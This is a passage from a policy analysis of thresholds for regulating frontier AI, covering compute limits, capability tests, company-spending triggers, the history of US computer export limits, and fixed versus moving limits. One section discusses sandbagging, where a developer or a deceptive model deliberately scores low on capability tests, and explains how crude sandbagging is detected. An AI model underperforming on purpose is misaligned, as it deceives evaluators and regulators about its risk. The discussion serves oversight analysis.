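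Now suppose the burden rises evenly from zero at 10^25 to €3 million at 2 × 10^25. There are 100 steps of 10^23 between the two, so each step avoided saves €30,000. Since it also costs €200,000 in profit, nobody trims. In general, trimming never pays if

R > B ÷ v

where R is the range over which the duties rise, B is the full burden and v is the profit lost for each unit of compute removed. Here B ÷ v is 15 steps, so any range wider than 0.15 × 10^25 is enough.

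Techniques that restore lost capability make v smaller. If a cheap method recovers nine-tenths of the lost profit, each step costs only €20,000, so trimming to save €30,000 becomes worthwhile again. To prevent this, the duties would have to be phased in over more than 150 steps, up to at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The strongest objection to scaling duties with compute is that many duties can't be imposed in part. A company can't report 40% of an incident, and a model with 40% of the necessary security is not secure. But legislators can introduce whole duties one at a time. If four duties cost €750,000 each and took effect at four well-spaced limits, developers would find it worthwhile to cut up to 3.75 × 10^23 FLOP to stay below each limit. If all four took effect at a single limit, cuts four times as large would be worthwhile.

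Heim and Koessler give a related reason for having several levels. They would attach light duties, such as notifying a regulator, to crude metrics, and reserve heavier duties for metrics that track risk more closely. This also reduces the incentive to game the crude metrics, because only light duties depend on them.

### Testing capabilities directly

A capability test seems to avoid the problem by measuring what the regulator cares about. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which came close to this. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Similarity would have been judged using standard benchmarks.

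Under that wording, a model would still have been covered if better methods later achieved the same performance with 10^25 operations. The final bill left the clause out. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of compute limits, calls it "a bit of a fudge" but says such fudges are sometimes necessary in a fast-moving industry.

Heim and Koessler are more doubtful about capability metrics. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answers a lot. The results also aren't available until training is under way, and developers can choose tests that suit them. Worst of all, a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test, or a deceptive model can do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging.

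Clumsy sandbagging is easy to detect. On 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 100 right. A score of 40 would be almost impossible by chance, and would show that the model recognised right answers and avoided them. But a model that deliberately scores about 100 can't be distinguished by its score from one that knows nothing. Evaluators can try to bring out hidden ability by training the model further on similar tasks, which Heim and Koessler recommend for thorough evaluations anyway, but failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

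Capability tests are safer for bringing models under a rule than for exempting them from it. A high score is good evidence of an ability, provided the model hasn't seen the answers in training, but a low score may only show that testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the ability. The EU uses benchmark results for both purposes, and a provider benefits from a low score when it challenges the presumption that its model poses systemic risk.

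Ball and Ramakrishnan raise what may be the strongest objection, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers legal duties. The public now depends on developers to do much of that looking.

Capability is also only a stand-in for risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a capability threshold can contain an unstated judgement about how much risk is tolerable. For example, whoever sets a threshold of 50% on a test of weapons knowledge has decided that the risk from a model scoring 49% is acceptable, even though the threshold looks technical.

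Testing every new model would also be expensive. Transformer argues that it would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer favors using compute only as a first filter.

Effective compute is a metric meant to combine compute and capability. It is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods of a given year, its effective compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This corrects for better algorithms, but calculating it requires choosing a performance test, and a developer can make its model underperform on that test too. Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation until researchers agree on how to measure it.

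### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have laws cover companies rather than models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies work at the frontier.

They begin by arguing that training compute is hard to define. A lawmaker would have to decide how to treat failed runs and models that keep learning while customers use them. They also describe a model over the limit that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the limit. The new model's abilities come partly from the old one, but an ordinary count of the new model's training compute would not show that.

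A limit on each model also does little to address the risk from many models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel is less dangerous than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train. Under their approach, the developer's duties cover all its work, so it gains nothing by dividing a system into smaller models or calling a new model an update. The developer might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found, whichever model they appeared in.

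A spending test would also cover start-ups that spend more than $1 billion a year on research but earn too little to meet the states' revenue tests.

But research spending is a cost, so Ball's earlier complaint about compute partly applies to it. A company well above $1 billion would have to leave the frontier to get under the limit, but one just above it might only need to change its accounting. Suppose a company spends $350 million on research staff and $1.6 billion on computing for both research and serving customers. If it assigns 40% of the computing to research, its total is $990 million. If it assigns 45%, the total is $1.07 billion. The same chips may do both jobs on the same day, so the company could honestly report either figure.

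The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could happen if powerful capabilities spread, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" for risks behind the frontier. They think the largest developers would still need special rules if that happened.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), a paper on improvements that come from outside the model, argues that company-based rules work poorly for open-weight models and decentralised development. Once a developer has published its weights, thousands of others can improve the model, and perhaps none of them will be large enough to regulate. Licensing rules could also favour established companies, and companies could come to treat compliance as a formality. The paper treats company-based rules as a foundation for more specific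 ones.

### What happened to the computer limits

When a threshold becomes outdated, a regulator can change the number, as the US government repeatedly did with its limits on computer exports. The table shows the level above which a computer needed a licence for export to countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Licence limit in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
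| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), presidents had revised the controls seven times since 1993 and raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

The last increase in the table shows how updating can go wrong. Congress required the president to justify each change by examining whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had and how those uses would affect national security. In its December 2001 justification, the government said that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the government had named as suppliers. By May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a server.

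The forecast had come from industry. A coalition of computer companies had asked for the change, and industry representatives told Defense officials that foreign competitors would otherwise capture the market and that China would be the most important customer in the long term. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally, but the department maintained that the review had been thorough.

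Other departments disagreed about whether the limit still mattered. The State Department accepted that the justification had shortcomings but thought clusters had made the computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance machine. If the analysis was right, raising the limit gave buyers something they could not easily build themselves.

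The government kept raising its MTOPS threshold even though government and industry specialists had told GAO in 2000 that MTOPS was an invalid measure, because it didn't account for clusters or new processor designs. The replacement came in April 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted Adjusted Peak Performance, which is measured in weighted trillions of operations per second. The change followed a December 2005 agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had again failed to address everything Congress required.

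Training-compute rules could have the same problem. Caputo (2025) argues that developers are moving away from improving models mainly through larger pre-training runs, with serious consequences for rules that assume this approach will continue. Changing the 10^25 threshold would not solve that problem.

### Fixed and moving limits

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many. They assumed that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it goes into training released models at first and 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their forecast ranges are 90% intervals.

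| Limit | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| One-tenth of the largest training run to date | 6 to 35 new models a year, with a median of 14 to 16 |

Under the moving limit, a regulator could plan for about 15 new models a year. The number of models above either fixed limit would grow faster each year. The forecast uses a database of notable models, so it may be too low. But it also includes models that the EU's rules would not cover, such as those sold only outside the EU.

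Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU limit to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They also considered tying the limit to the largest known training run, and noted that developers could influence it. If the limit were a tenth of the largest known run, and that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. A company that announced a run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the limit to 2 × 10^26, and models between the old and new limits would no longer be covered. A company that wanted its rivals to stay covered could keep the limit low by not disclosing its own largest run.

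Developers could also delay a release until the limit rises. If the limit tracks the largest training run, and that run grows fivefold a year, a limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP reaches 10^26 in about five months. A developer with a model at 10^26 could wait until then, though five months is a long time to hold back a product in this industry. If the limit changed only at scheduled reviews, the developer could plan releases around the review dates.

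Ball sees a dilemma in updating the limit. If the limit rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. Transformer accepts the first outcome because its aim is to detect new dangers when they first appear, which will probably be in the largest models. It leaves open how to deal with those dangers once they spread.

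### Certainty or discretion

When a rule sets an exact number, a company knows what it may do, but it can also design products around that number, as Nvidia did with the A800. If officials have discretion instead, the company has no number to design around, but it can't be sure that a product is lawful until they decide.

Suppose a chip for one market costs $500 million to design and would earn $900 million before subtracting that cost. If the chip meets a published limit, the maker expects to gain $400 million. If there is instead a 50% chance that officials will block the finished chip, the maker expects to lose $50 million and doesn't start. That may please an official who dislikes the chip, but the same uncertainty would also stop a harmless product with the same figures.

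Discretion also makes it harder to treat companies equally. A published limit applies to every company, and rivals can check whether a product meets it, whereas an unpublished letter binds only the company that receives it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the US advocacy group ARI, objects that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If developers don't know the criteria, they can't design around them, but they also can't plan to meet them.

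Regulators have not settled on either fixed thresholds or discretion. In 2022 the US Commerce Department promised to judge chips by their technical parameters, but a year later its secretary threatened to control any chip redesigned to get around them. California Governor Gavin Newsom objected to relying on cost and computation when he vetoed SB 1047, then signed a law with the same compute threshold. The European Commission uses a numerical threshold but has the power to depart from it.

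Industry has usually wanted clear limits, preferably higher ones. In 2001, computer companies asked for a higher limit, and Nvidia later defended its chips by pointing to the published rules. Critics disagree about what should replace a flawed threshold. Ball first wanted to drop compute as a trigger for regulating models, then proposed a threshold based on company spending. Hooker doubts that any fixed compute limit can keep up with changes in AI. Transformer replies that the alternatives would burden small companies more.

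Officials could reduce the conflict by ruling on a design before a company builds it. The company would learn whether its design was restricted, and the ruling would not give others a number to design around. The US notification procedure for some chips, with its 25-day review, worked roughly like this, except that it came after a customer had placed an order. Advance rulings would need engineers who can judge a design quickly. Officials would also have to publish enough of their reasoning to show companies that they were being treated alike, though the more they published, the more the rulings would resemble a numerical limit.
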